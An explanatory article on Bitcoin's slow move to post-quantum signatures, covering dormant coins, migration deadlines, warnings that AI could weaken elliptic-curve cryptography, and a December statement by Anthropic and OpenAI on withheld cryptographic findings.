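Switching to post-quantum signatures is difficult for Bitcoin partly because they take up more space. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the NIST standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for ECDSA. With larger signatures, either each block would hold fewer transactions or blocks would have to be larger, which would require more storage and bandwidth. Earlier proposals that increased the load on Bitcoin's network caused long disputes, some of which split the network in two.

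Bitcoin's proposed upgrade for quantum resistance, BIP-360, was still a draft in late October, according to Stone. Even after Bitcoin's users adopt a new scheme, each owner will have to move their coins to a new kind of address.

Some owners can't do that because they have died or lost their keys. Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoin in the old pay-to-public-key format, and they estimate that up to 2.3 million vulnerable bitcoin of all types may be dormant. They say the Bitcoin community could leave the dormant coins for whoever first builds a quantum computer that can take them, make them unspendable, or limit how quickly anyone can spend them.

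Governments could also create rules for "digital salvage", similar to those for recovering treasure from sunken ships. Babbush and colleagues suggest that lawmakers legalise salvage as a fallback while encouraging the community to make the coins unspendable. Making them unspendable takes property from owners who might still return, but leaving them spendable could give criminals or a hostile state tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

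In September, a separate contest lowered the cost of making a quantum-safe Bitcoin transaction from about $320 to $67. That is still far too expensive for everyday payments, but someone with a large holding might be willing to pay it.

Bitcoin has no target date for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography, though other organisations have set them. In 2022 the US government set a goal of 2035 for federal agencies, and a 2024 NIST draft proposed disallowing ECDSA after 2035. Google's target is 2029. Ethereum's developers were aiming for December 2029 when The Block wrote about the contest in September, but by 1 December they had moved their target to mid-2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security*.

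### Drake's warning about ordinary computers

The new Ethereum target also covers the threat of an attack using ordinary computers. On 7 October, Justin Drake told cryptocurrency holders to "brace for the possibility" that AI would break the mathematics behind their wallets, "in the worst case in months not years". He meant that an AI system might find a faster way to solve the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem on ordinary computers. Such an attack would not need quantum hardware, so the contest's scores would be irrelevant.

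Drake had worked on both ECDSA.Fail and Google's white paper, but his warning was not based on results from either, because both deal only with quantum attacks. He later said the risk might appear in 2027 or 2028.

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at Coinbase, replied that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that the mathematics had weakened. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, advised people not to rush to move their funds. Lindell's employer depends on public confidence in cryptocurrencies, but he was right that nobody had published an attack. Drake was describing something that might happen, so a lack of evidence in October couldn't rule it out.

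### The December statement

On 2 December, three US federal bodies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency, one of the three, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions.

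Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods.

The statement says that NIST's post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography by the end of June 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier. They also say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop attacks.

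The statement does not mention Bitcoin or ECDSA.Fail. The price of bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement appeared, then fell back the same afternoon. Traders had little information, because the companies had not said whether the weaknesses affected elliptic curves.

The New York Times then reported on 7 December that they did. According to Stone, one of the newspaper's sources said that only a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography appeared to be exposed. The Ethereum Foundation has called one curve, BN254, insecure. BN254 has extra mathematical structure that makes it useful for zero-knowledge proofs. The secp256k1 curve lacks this structure, so a weakness in BN254 need not apply to it.

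These findings make Drake's warning more credible than it seemed in October, because AI models have now found real weaknesses in cryptography that people use. The findings still don't show that anyone can forge a Bitcoin signature with an ordinary computer. Stone advises that ordinary holders don't need to move their coins for now, and that scams offering to "migrate" them are a bigger risk.
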